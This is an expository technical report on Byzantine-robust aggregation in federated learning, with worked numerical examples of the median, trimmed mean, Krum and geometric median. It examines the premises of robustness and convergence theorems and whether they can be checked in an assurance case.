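# The statistical premises of Byzantine-robust aggregation and whether they can be checked

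## Federated training, hostile clients and the aggregation rules

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a way of training one machine-learning model with many participants when some of them may be faulty or hostile. It is used in federated learning, where the data stay with the people or organisations that hold them. A central server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on private data and returns only the update, and the server merges the updates. Saboteurs can exploit the merging step, so since the mid-2010s researchers have proposed replacements for the usual average, with theorems that bound how far a minority of saboteurs can push the result. The theorems rest on premises about how much honest updates vary, how similar the honest participants' data are, and how many saboteurs there can be. Anyone relying on such a theorem for a running system needs to know whether its premises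 hold for that system.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind the photos and typed text on phones, which would make good training data but are too private or too bulky to collect. At the start of each round, a server sends the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does, to a random fraction of the participants, called clients. Each client then uses its own data to work out how to change the parameters to reduce the model's loss (a measure of its error) on that data.

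In the simplest version the client returns a gradient, the vector that points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and the server steps the other way. In federated averaging, the version McMahan and colleagues recommend, the client takes several such steps by itself and returns the model it ends up with. The word "update" covers both a gradient and a change in parameters. If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the gradients of the $n$ clients in a round, $w_t$ the current parameters and $\eta$ the step size, plain averaging with equal weights gives

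$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i .$$

Robust methods change only the average in this formula, replacing it with another function of the $n$ updates, called the aggregation rule.

McMahan and colleagues note in their 2016 paper that one user's data will not be representative of the population, so even honest clients' updates differ from the start. Averaging also does not require knowing who sent which update, so updates could travel over an anonymising network. This would help privacy but make it harder for the server to tell how many clients one attacker controls. The paper lists corrupted updates among the practical problems of a deployed system but does not address them.

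### What a malicious client can do

The server cannot see a client's data, so it cannot directly check that the client computed its update as asked. In 1982, Leslie Lamport and colleagues used the term Byzantine, after a puzzle about treacherous generals, for failures in which a machine may do anything. A Byzantine or malicious client is one that may send any vector. This definition includes accidents such as a stalled process or a broken sensor, but the theorems also cover deliberate attacks. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that malicious clients may know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that all the others propose, and coordinate. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) likewise allows collusion and complete knowledge of the system. The letter $f$ stands for the number of malicious clients among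 the $n$ clients.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) say an attacker could gain control of several clients by compromising devices that already take part or by registering fake ones. Their attacker then crafts updates that push the shared model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have moved. To estimate the worst possible damage, they consider an attacker who knows every honest client's data, which they concede is rare in practice. Their weaker attacker knows only what is on the devices it controls.

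Such an attack degrades the model as a whole. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies it as availability poisoning and separates it from targeted and backdoor poisoning, where the attacker wants wrong answers on a small set of chosen inputs. The robustness theorems concern availability poisoning. They bound the distance between the aggregate and the honest average, but a change within that bound could in principle still affect the model's answers on a few inputs.

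The meaning of "Byzantine" varies a little between papers. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) ranks attackers by what they can alter. The weakest alters its training data once, before training begins. A stronger one alters the data afresh each round after reading the current model, and a still stronger one replaces the local computation altogether. The paper reserves "Byzantine" for a client that can also cheat inside secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined total of the clients' updates. Most other authors apply the word to any client that can send an arbitrary vector, and this report does the same.

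When some clients are malicious, the server aims to minimise the honest loss, which is the average loss over the honest clients. This average excludes malicious clients because they have no loss worth minimising. The server has to minimise it without knowing which clients are honest.

### Why a plain average fails

One malicious client is enough. Suppose that the model has a single parameter and that five honest clients send the values 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which add up to 5.1. A sixth client wants the average to come out at −1, so that the model moves the wrong way. It sends −11.1, and (5.1 − 11.1)/6 is −1. Blanchard and colleagues prove the general statement: for any rule of the form $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$ on the clients' vectors $V_i$, a malicious client in last place obtains whatever result $U$ it likes by sending

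$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i .$$

Reweighting does not help unless the server gives the culprit a weight of zero, and for that it would have to know the culprit.

A natural alternative to averaging is to select the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this rule tolerates one malicious client but not two. If two colluders join the five honest clients above, the first can send 100 and the second can send the mean of all seven values, including its own, which is about 17.5. The server then selects the second colluder's value, because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. The value of 100 is too far from the others to be selected and only pulls the mean away from the honest values.

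### Four robust rules

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the values of the first coordinate across all $n$ updates and keeps the middle one (or the mean of the middle two, if $n$ is even), then does the same for every other coordinate. An extreme value counts only as above or below the middle, so making it more extreme does not change the result.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also sorts the values in each coordinate. The server picks an assumed maximum $\hat f$ of malicious clients, deletes the $\hat f$ largest and the $\hat f$ smallest values, and averages the remaining $n - 2\hat f$. Yin and colleagues, who analysed both of these rules, write the number deleted at each end as a fraction β of the clients. For the rule to work, $\hat f$ must be at least as large as the true $f$.

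Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, works on whole vectors:

1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It keeps the $n - \hat f - 2$ smallest of these distances and adds them up. The sum is that update's score.
3. It selects the update with the lowest score and uses it unchanged as the aggregate.

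Krum leaves far-away vectors out of the score, which defeats the trick with 100 and 17.5 because a value in the empty middle has no close neighbours. Krum's original guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$. Krum compares all pairs of vectors, so its work grows with $n^2$, and with many clients it needs more computation than the other selection and sorting rules.

Later papers alter Krum slightly but keep the name. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) discards only the $\hat f$ farthest vectors, where the original discards $\hat f + 1$, and proves its bounds for the modified version. This difference can change which client's vector the rule selects.

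The geometric median is the point $z$ that minimises the sum of plain distances to the updates,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - V_i \rVert .$$

Squaring the distances in this formula would give the average instead. Without the square, a distant vector has no more influence than a near one, and Pillutla and colleagues cite the classical result that the geometric median withstands arbitrary corruption of up to half the total weight. The geometric median has no closed formula, so the server approximates it iteratively. *FedSECA* (2024) describes the usual procedure, a smoothed form of Weiszfeld's algorithm. The server starts from a guess, weights every update by one over its distance to the guess (with a small floor on the distance to avoid dividing by zero), takes the weighted average as the new guess, and repeats. Because each step is an average, Pillutla and colleagues can run the procedure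 on top of secure aggregation. Their guarantee then covers clients that send false updates but otherwise follow the protocol.

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median are the same in one dimension but can differ in higher dimensions. If three clients send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the middle value of every coordinate is 0, so the coordinate-wise median is the zero vector. Applying it would leave the model unchanged, which no client proposed. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which here is also the mean.

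In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) compare four aggregation rules and note that the true number of malicious clients, $f$, is usually unknown in applications. Krum and the trimmed mean take an assumed maximum for this number as a setting, while the two medians do not. The medians still require that fewer than half of the clients be malicious.

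### Seven clients, worked through

The five honest clients send the same values as before, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two malicious clients both send 10. Here $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, and the server's guess, $\hat f = 2$, is correct. The server is meant to estimate the honest mean, 1.02, which it cannot compute.

For Krum, each value's score comes from its $7 - 2 - 2 = 3$ nearest neighbours:

| Value | Three nearest others | Sum of squared distances |
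|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 10 (either one) | 10, 1.4, 1.1 | 153.17 |

Krum picks 0.9, and the variant of Allouah and colleagues would pick 1.0. The two tens are at distance zero from each other, which improves their Krum scores, but each needs two more neighbours, and the only ones left are the distant honest values. The trimmed mean drops 0.7, 0.9 and both tens, then averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4.

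| Rule | Needs an assumed maximum? | Result | Distance from 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | no | 3.59 | 2.57 |
| Coordinate-wise median | no | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Trimmed mean | yes | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| Krum | yes | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Geometric median (exact) | no | 1.1 | 0.08 |

The order of the robust rules in this table is specific to these numbers, but the way the results respond to a change in the attack does generalise. If both malicious clients send a million, the plain mean rises to about 285,715 and the other four results do not change. The attackers still have some influence, since sending −10 would shift the median from 1.1 to 0.9. If the server had set $\hat f = 1$, the trimmed mean would have deleted only one of the two tens and been 2.88.

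The geometric median is usually approximated in steps. Starting from the plain mean, 3.59, the procedure moves to 2.27, then 1.59, then 1.34, on its way to 1.1. *FedSECA* stops after three steps in its experiments. A proof about the exact geometric median applies only to the point the procedure converges to, so a server that stops early needs a bound that allows for the remaining gap, such as the one Pillutla and colleagues give.

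### Premises in an assurance argument

In many safety-critical industries, the people responsible for a system must explain in writing why others should trust it. The core of that document is an assurance argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines such an argument as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim". The overall claim comes first, for instance "two compromised hospitals cannot ruin the jointly trained model". Narrower claims support it, and further claims support those, until the chains end in evidence such as test reports or proofs. Some chains end in an assumption instead, which Adelard, a firm that makes software for writing these arguments, describes as a supporting proposition that has no support within the argument. Anyone using the notation must mark assumptions as such.

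When a robustness theorem is used as evidence in an assurance case, someone has to account for each of its premises. A premise is enforced by design when the server's code makes it true whatever the clients do. For example, if the server shortens every update longer than 1 to length 1, showing that no update exceeds length 1 requires evidence only about the code. Measurement can support other premises. A group of hospitals might run a trial among sites it has audited and record how widely their updates scatter, but that evidence is only as good as the trial's resemblance to later operation. The remaining premises can only be declared as assumptions, preferably with reasons. "At most two of the seven hospitals are compromised" will often be one of these. Declaring an assumption tells the reader what the conclusion depends on, but doesn't make the assumption more probable. As iTeh's *Systems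 and software engineering* (2022) summarises it, the international standard on assurance cases sets terms and layout but places no requirements on the quality of the content, so a case can meet the standard and still be weak.

Suppose that none of the clients behind the seven numbers is malicious, and that the two tens come from hospitals whose patients are unlike the rest. The server receives exactly the same updates as before, but the honest mean is now 3.59, which is what the plain average gives. The trimmed mean gives 1.17 because it discards four honest values, including those from both unusual hospitals. This result is consistent with the theorems, which tie the permitted error to the spread of the honest updates, and that spread is now large. Whether 1.17 is a good answer depends on facts about the clients that the seven numbers do not contain. We can be certain of a theorem's conclusion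 in a real system only as far as we know that its premises hold there, so we need to ask how anyone could know whether each premise holds.

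## What the robustness theorems promise and what they assume

The guarantee for a trained model has two parts, which rest on different premises. A property of the aggregation rule limits how far one round's aggregate can lie from the honest average. A convergence theorem then shows how errors of that size, repeated every round, affect the model.

### A bound on the error of one round

Earlier papers had analysed each rule with its own definition of robustness. Allouah and colleagues replaced these with a common yardstick, (f, κ)-robustness. An aggregation rule $F$ has this property if, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n - f$ clients,

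$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_i$ is the update from client $i$, $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$, and $|S| = n - f$ is the number of clients in $S$. The left side is the squared distance between the aggregate and $\bar{x}_S$. On the right, the sum divided by $|S|$ is the variance of the updates in $S$, meaning their mean squared distance from $\bar{x}_S$. The multiplier κ is the robustness coefficient.

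The set $S$ stands for the honest clients. The server does not know which clients are honest, so, as Chen and colleagues explain, the inequality has to hold for every set of $n - f$ clients. In the example with seven clients and $f = 2$, there are 21 such sets, and a single κ has to cover them all. If the honest clients sent 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, their mean is 1.02 and their variance 0.054. The median of all seven values, 1.1, then has a squared error of 0.0064, or 0.12 times the variance. If the honest clients sent 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 10 and 10, their mean is 4.7 and their variance 18.7. The same median then has a squared error of 12.96, or 0.69 times the variance.

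The inequality holds for any vectors. The honest updates need not resemble one another, follow a particular distribution, or even be gradients. The only premise is that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, with $f$ below $n/2$. Variance and heterogeneity affect only the size of the permitted error, so if the honest updates scatter ten times as widely, the permitted error is ten times as large. (By contrast, Krum's original 2017 guarantee required the spread of honest updates to be small compared with the gradient.) Calculating the bound's numerical value requires the variance of the honest updates, which the server cannot compute without knowing which updates are honest.

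### How small the coefficient can be

No rule can have a coefficient κ below $f/(n-2f)$. Allouah and colleagues prove this with a small construction, shown here for $n = 20$ and $f = 4$. Sixteen clients send 0 and four send 1. If the sixteen zeros are the honest updates, the honest variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest clients might instead be the four that sent 1 and twelve of those that sent 0. Their updates have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. κ is therefore at least 1/3. If $f$ is at least half of $n$, the clients that sent 1 could also make up a full set of $n-f$ honest clients, and the rule would have to return both 0 and 1.

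Allouah and colleagues also prove coefficients for the four robust rules. The coefficients for Krum and the trimmed mean hold when the server sets the assumed maximum to the same $f$. The last column of the table gives the square root of κ, the permitted distance in units of the honest standard deviation (the square root of the variance defined above).

| Rule | Proven coefficient κ | κ at n = 20, f = 4 | Permitted distance |
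|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 7.11 | 2.67 |
| Geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 7.11 | 2.67 |
| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 8 | 2.83 |

These guarantees are weak in absolute terms. If the server could pick one honest client at random and use only its update, the expected squared error would equal the honest variance, a ratio of 1. All four proven coefficients at $n = 20$, $f = 4$ are larger than 1. However, the rules keep the error bounded whatever the malicious clients send, which a plain average does not do because it has no finite κ.

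The table also leaves out the number of parameters. Earlier analyses included it in the coefficients of the coordinate-wise rules, and Allouah and colleagues removed it. It still matters because the variance is summed over all coordinates. If each of a million parameters has a standard deviation of 0.01 across the honest clients, the whole update has a standard deviation of 10. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, point out that the definition obscures this dependence, and that other averaging methods achieve errors that do not grow with the number of parameters.

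### Where the constants come from

The short proof for Krum shows why the constants are loose. It covers the variant used by Allouah and colleagues, which scores each vector by the squared distances to its $n - f$ nearest vectors, including itself. Here $V$ denotes the honest variance.

1. Krum selects the vector with the lowest score. That score is no higher than the average score of the honest vectors, which is at most $2(n-f)V$.
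2. The selected vector has $n-f$ nearest vectors, and only $f$ clients are malicious, so at least $n-2f$ of these neighbours are honest.
3. For each honest neighbour, the squared distance from the selected vector to the honest mean is at most twice its squared distance to the neighbour plus twice the neighbour's squared distance to the mean. Adding this up over the honest neighbours gives $(n-2f)\cdot\text{error}^2 \le 4(n-f)V + 2(n-f)V$.

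Dividing by $n-2f$ gives $\kappa = 6(n-f)/(n-2f)$, the formula in the table. The factor of 6 comes partly from weighting the two distances in step 3 equally. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, choose the weights optimally, which reduces the factor to $(\sqrt{2}+1)^2 \approx 5.83$ and Krum's coefficient in the example from 8 to 7.77.

Bareilles and colleagues also distinguish a value of κ for which the inequality has been proved from the smallest value for which it holds. Earlier papers had conflated the two, and some coefficients they described as tight are not. For Krum with an even number of clients, Bareilles and colleagues prove that the smallest value is at least $(n-2)/(n-2f+2)$. At $n = 20$, $f = 4$, this bound is 1.29, so the smallest value lies between 1.29 and 7.77. They leave open the exact values for the trimmed mean and the two medians.

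Nothing in the example behind the figure of 1.29 looks like an attack. Of sixteen honest clients, nine send 1 and seven send 0, so the honest mean is 0.5625 and the variance is 0.246. The four malicious clients all send 0. With eleven zeros against nine ones, Krum selects 0, and the squared error is 0.316, or 1.29 times the variance. Both medians also return 0, so their coefficients are at least 1.29 too. The trimmed mean drops four values from each end, averages the remaining seven zeros and five ones, and returns 0.417, with a squared error of only 0.09 times the variance.

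This difference persists when malicious clients are rare. With one malicious client among a thousand, the lower limit is 0.001 and the trimmed mean's proven coefficient is 0.006, but Krum's is still about 6 and that of the medians about 4. Better proofs could not bring Krum or the medians close to the limit, because when the honest clients split almost evenly between two values, a single malicious client can decide which value these rules return. The trimmed mean has what the papers call the optimal order, meaning that its coefficient shrinks in proportion to $f/n$, as the lower limit does, provided that $f$ is not close to half the clients.

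Averaging more vectors helps Krum as well. MultiKrum, which Blanchard and colleagues mentioned as an extension of Krum, averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores instead of returning only the best one. Practitioners often prefer it, but Bareilles and colleagues say it had no robustness proof before theirs. By their formulas, its coefficient is between 1.33 and 4.43 when $n = 20$, $f = 4$ and $m = n - f$. Gaucher and colleagues give a coefficient of $2f/(n-3f)$, or 1.0 in the same case, for a rule that limits the influence of distant vectors. That formula makes sense only when fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

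### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues propose a more general repair, nearest-neighbour mixing, which can be applied before any robust rule. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates nearest to it, including the update itself, and then applies the rule to these averages.

In the example with seven clients, each of the five small values has the other four as its nearest neighbours, so all five become 1.02. Each 10 becomes the average of 10, 10, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.0, which is 4.7. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum now all return 1.02, the honest mean.

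Mixing does not usually work this perfectly, but the reason it works is general. Each mixed vector averages $n - f$ updates and so does the honest mean. The two groups can differ in at most $f$ members, and the rest cancel out. Allouah and colleagues prove that the variance of the honest clients' mixed vectors, plus the squared distance by which mixing shifts their average, is at most $8f/(n-f)$ times the original variance. It follows that a rule with coefficient κ has, after mixing, a coefficient of at most

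$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1) .$$

If κ is bounded by a constant, as it is for Krum and the medians when $f$ is not close to $n/2$, then κ′ shrinks in proportion to $f/n$, so mixing gives these rules the optimal order. For Krum, Chen and colleagues simplify the upper bound to $56f/(n-2f)$, which is 56 times the lower limit for every $n$ and $f$.

A factor of 56 leaves room for the proven constant to get worse, and with twenty clients it soon does:

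| Malicious clients f, with n = 20 | Krum | Krum after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |

The formula guarantees an improvement for Krum only when the fraction of malicious clients is below a threshold slightly under a tenth, and it never guarantees one for the trimmed mean. At $n = 20$ and $f = 4$, a fifth of the clients are malicious, so the smallest number that a proof supports comes from a rule without mixing.

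Mixing can still reduce the actual error. In the example with nine honest ones, seven honest zeros and four malicious zeros, mixing turns each 1 into 0.5625 and each 0 into 0.3125. Krum and the medians now return 0.3125, and the squared error falls from 1.29 to 0.25 times the variance. Allouah and colleagues also found that mixing improved the trimmed mean in their experiments, although the formula gives no reason to expect it. They suspect that an average-case analysis, rather than a worst-case one, could explain the improvement.

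### From one round to a trained model

The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues covers gradient descent that aggregates with a robust rule instead of the average. In round $t$, every honest client $i$ computes the exact gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(w_t)$ of its own loss on all its data. The server then updates $w_t$ to $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta R_t$, where $R_t$ is the aggregate, and stops after $T$ rounds.

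The server approximates the gradient of the honest loss $\mathcal{L}_H$ by $R_t = \nabla\mathcal{L}_H(w_t) + e_t$, where $e_t$ is the aggregation error. Gaucher and colleagues take this view further and treat the whole subject as ordinary gradient descent with an inexact gradient.

Two premises connect the error to the model. Bounded heterogeneity means that the variance across the honest clients' gradients never exceeds a constant $G^2$. (A looser version, with a second constant $B$, lets the variance grow with the honest gradient.) Together with (f, κ)-robustness, it gives

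$$\lVert e_t \rVert^2 \le \kappa G^2 \quad\text{in every round.}$$

Smoothness means that the gradient of the honest loss cannot change abruptly: between two models, it changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between them. With the step size $\eta = 1/L$, this leads to

$$\mathcal{L}_H(w_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}_H(w_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2L}\Big( \lVert e_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}_H(w_t) \rVert^2 \Big).$$

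The honest loss is certain to fall as long as the honest gradient is longer than the error. Far from a solution, the gradient is long and training makes progress. Once the gradient's squared length falls to $\kappa G^2$, the malicious clients may be able to cancel it.

The example with the ones and zeros shows how this can happen. Suppose that at some model, nine honest clients have the gradient 1, seven have the gradient 0, and the malicious clients send 0. The honest gradient is 0.5625, so the honest loss could still fall, but the coordinate-wise median is 0 and the model does not move. The honest clients therefore compute the same gradients in the next round, and if the malicious clients keep sending 0, the model never moves again.

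Adding up the inequality over all $T$ rounds and writing $\mathcal{L}^*$ for the lowest value of the honest loss gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}_H(w_t) \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa G^2 + \frac{2L\,\big(\mathcal{L}_H(w_0) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)}{T} .$$

More training shrinks the last term, which measures how far the model had to travel from its starting point. It does not shrink $\kappa G^2$, because a new error can enter in every round. For the trimmed mean with $n = 20$ and $f = 4$, if $G = 1$ and the numerator of the last term is 100, the bound is 3.67 after 100 rounds and 2.68 after 10,000, and it never drops below 2.67. If all honest clients had the same gradient at every model, $G$ would be zero and the bound would approach zero with more training.

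The published theorem is about one particular model, $\hat{w}$, which the server returns at the end. The server cannot see the honest gradients, so it chooses the model at which the aggregate was shortest. For this model, Allouah and colleagues state that

$$\lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\hat{w}) \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,\big(\mathcal{L}_H(w_0) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)}{T} .$$

The factor of 4 is uncertain because the last step of the printed proof equates the honest gradient at $\hat{w}$ with the aggregate there, although the two can differ in length by up to $\sqrt{\kappa}\,G$. Bounding that difference with the triangle inequality gives a floor of $9\kappa G^2$ instead. The bound on the average over rounds does not rely on this step. A server that returns a model drawn at random from all the rounds can use that bound directly, with a floor of $\kappa G^2$ on the expected squared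 gradient.

A better algorithm could lower the floor but not remove it. Allouah and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below $\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2$ ($0.083\,G^2$ in the example) for all honest losses that meet the premises. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the final error into a Byzantine error that persists however long training lasts and an optimisation error that training can make as small as desired, and proves lower bounds for both.

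Most real systems add sampling noise, because clients compute their gradients on random batches of data. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, show that this noise adds a second floor proportional to $\kappa\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the noise. Clients can remove this second floor by sending momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, but the floor from heterogeneity remains. With momentum, Allouah and colleagues prove a floor of $36\kappa G^2$. Their result covers only the expected squared gradient, so a single training run can do worse.

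### The premises, one by one

The theorem for exact gradients needs everything in this table.

| Premise | What it requires | Where it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of malicious clients | At most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, with $f < n/2$ | Every round, with the same clients honest throughout |
| Robust rule | The rule is (f, κ)-robust for this $f$ | All possible input vectors |
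| Bounded heterogeneity | The variance across honest clients' gradients is at most $G^2$ | All models; honest clients only |
| Smoothness | The gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two models | All pairs of models; honest loss only |
| Loss bounded below | The honest loss has a finite lowest value | All models; honest loss only |
| Exact gradients | Each honest client returns its true gradient at the current model | Every honest client, every round |
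| Step size | The server uses $\eta = 1/L$ | Every round |

A proof establishes the rule's robustness, and the server's code sets the step size. Setting it correctly requires a valid $L$. A function that meets the smoothness condition for one value of $L$ also meets it for every larger value, so too large an $L$ only slows training. If the chosen $L$ is too small, the theorem does not apply.

The heterogeneity premise is very demanding because it must hold for "all models", meaning every setting of the parameters, including settings that no training run will reach. The proof uses the premise only at the models $w_0, \dots, w_{T-1}$ that the server sends out, but malicious clients influence which models those are. A group of hospitals that measures $G$ in a trial without attackers has therefore measured it at different models from those that an attacked run would produce.

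"Every round" also matters more in federated learning than in the theorem's setting, where all $n$ clients reply each time. The server in McMahan and colleagues' scheme invites a random fraction of the clients, so the number of malicious clients among those invited can change from round to round, and the honest clients in one round may have a different average loss from the honest clients overall. Federated averaging also departs from the theorem because its clients take several steps before they reply, so they do not return a gradient at the current model. The bound on a single round still applies to these updates, since it applies to any vectors, but the convergence theorem would need a new proof.

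The theorems do not assume that the honest loss is convex, which matters because the losses of neural networks are not. They also do not assume that clients' data are independent or come from a common distribution, though $G$ must be finite.

### What the conclusion covers

If all the premises hold, the honest loss has a small gradient at the returned model. The model is then nearly stationary, meaning that small changes to its parameters would barely change the average loss of the honest clients. Allouah and colleagues aim for this because finding the global minimum of a non-convex loss is computationally intractable in general. The model may be close to a good minimum, but it may also be on a plateau or at a saddle point where the loss is still high. The theorem does not bound the model's error rate or guarantee that the model resembles the one the honest clients would have trained by themselves.

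A stronger conclusion holds for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount μ. Gaucher and colleagues bound the loss itself, showing that if heterogeneity is limited by $G$ alone, the honest loss ends up at most $\kappa G^2/\mu$ above its minimum after long training. This result can apply to a regularised linear model, but it does not extend to neural networks.

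The honest loss is also an average over the examples that honest clients train on. A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker on a road sign. If no honest client has examples with the trigger, the model's answers to such inputs do not affect the honest loss or its gradient. Two models can then have the same honest loss and the same small gradient even though only one has the backdoor.

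Averaging over clients can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose that fifteen honest clients have the gradient −1 and one, a hospital with unusual patients, has the gradient 15. The honest average is 0, so the model is stationary, even though the hospital's loss would fall steeply if the parameter were lowered. If four malicious clients join and send −1, like the majority, all four robust rules return −1. The server then raises the parameter, which slightly lowers the fifteen clients' losses and sharply raises the hospital's. The squared error is 1 and the honest variance is 15, so their ratio is about 0.07, far inside the bound for every rule.

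## The bounded-variance premise

Clients that compute their gradients on random batches of data add sampling noise to their updates. The earliest robustness theorems hold only when this noise is small.

### Sampling noise and heterogeneity

The literature uses "variance" both for sampling noise and for heterogeneity, the differences between clients that hold different data. Suppose a model has one parameter and two hospitals have true gradients of 1 and 3. With batches of 25 examples, each hospital's updates scatter around its own true gradient with a standard deviation of 2. With batches of 2,500, the standard deviation falls to 0.2, but the true gradients are still 2 apart.

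*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) bounds the two kinds of variation in separate premises, each with its own constant. One constant bounds the expected squared distance between a client's batch gradient and that client's true gradient. The other, which corresponds to $G^2$ in the convergence theorem, bounds the spread of the true gradients. If all clients draw fresh examples from the same distribution each round, their true gradients are the same and only sampling noise remains. The first theorem about Krum assumes this situation.

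### Krum's theorem of 2017

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient $g$. They write the total noise, the root-mean-square distance between an honest update and $g$, as $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The theorem requires at least $2f + 3$ clients and

$$\eta(n,f)\cdot\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)} .$$

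Under these premises, Krum's output lies on average within $\eta(n,f)\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ of $g$ (η here is not the step size). Since that distance is less than the length of $g$, the average output forms an acute angle with $g$, and a small enough step against it lowers the loss. The theorem also bounds the second, third and fourth moments of the output, so occasional huge steps cannot undo the progress.

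With $n = 20$ and $f = 4$, η is about 9.55, so the total noise must stay below 10.5% of the gradient's length. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls the ratio of noise to gradient length the "variance-to-norm ratio", although its numerator is a standard deviation.

Much of this strictness comes from the proof. The (f, κ)-robustness of Allouah and colleagues implies a condition of the same kind. The average of the honest updates has mean $g$, and the expected variance of the honest updates around that average is $1 - 1/(n-f)$ times the noise variance. The expected output of a rule with coefficient κ therefore differs from $g$ by at most $\sqrt{\kappa\,(1 - 1/(n-f))}$ times the total noise. The last column applies this bound to the variant of Krum that Allouah and colleagues analyse.

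| Clients n | Malicious f | η(n, f) | Largest ratio, 2017 theorem | Largest ratio, from κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 6.5 | 15.4% | 41% |
| 20 | 4 | 9.55 | 10.5% | 37% |
| 20 | 8 | 28.4 | 3.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 20 | 36.1 | 2.8% | 36% |

Under the 2017 theorem, increasing the number of clients from 20 to 100 while keeping the same fraction malicious reduces the permitted noise by almost three quarters. With the newer coefficient, the permitted noise hardly changes. For the trimmed mean at $n = 20$ and $f = 4$, the same calculation gives a permitted ratio of 63%.

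### The gap in Krum's proof

Karimireddy and colleagues found that the original analysis does not account for selection. The noise assumption applies to a client named in advance, such as client 7, whose squared distance from $g$ averages $d\sigma^2$ over many draws. Krum chooses its client based on the updates, so the assumption does not give that client's average noise.

Suppose that each of sixteen honest clients sends 4 with probability 1/16 and otherwise sends 0. The mean is 0.25 and each client's variance is 0.94. In 64% of rounds, at least one client sends 4, whose squared distance from the mean is 14.1, fifteen times the variance. Krum would not normally select such an isolated value, but this cannot be proved from a bound for a fixed client. Karimireddy and colleagues show that replacing the selected client with the worst honest one can increase the bound by a factor as large as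 the number of vectors, and that for some distributions this factor is essentially unavoidable.

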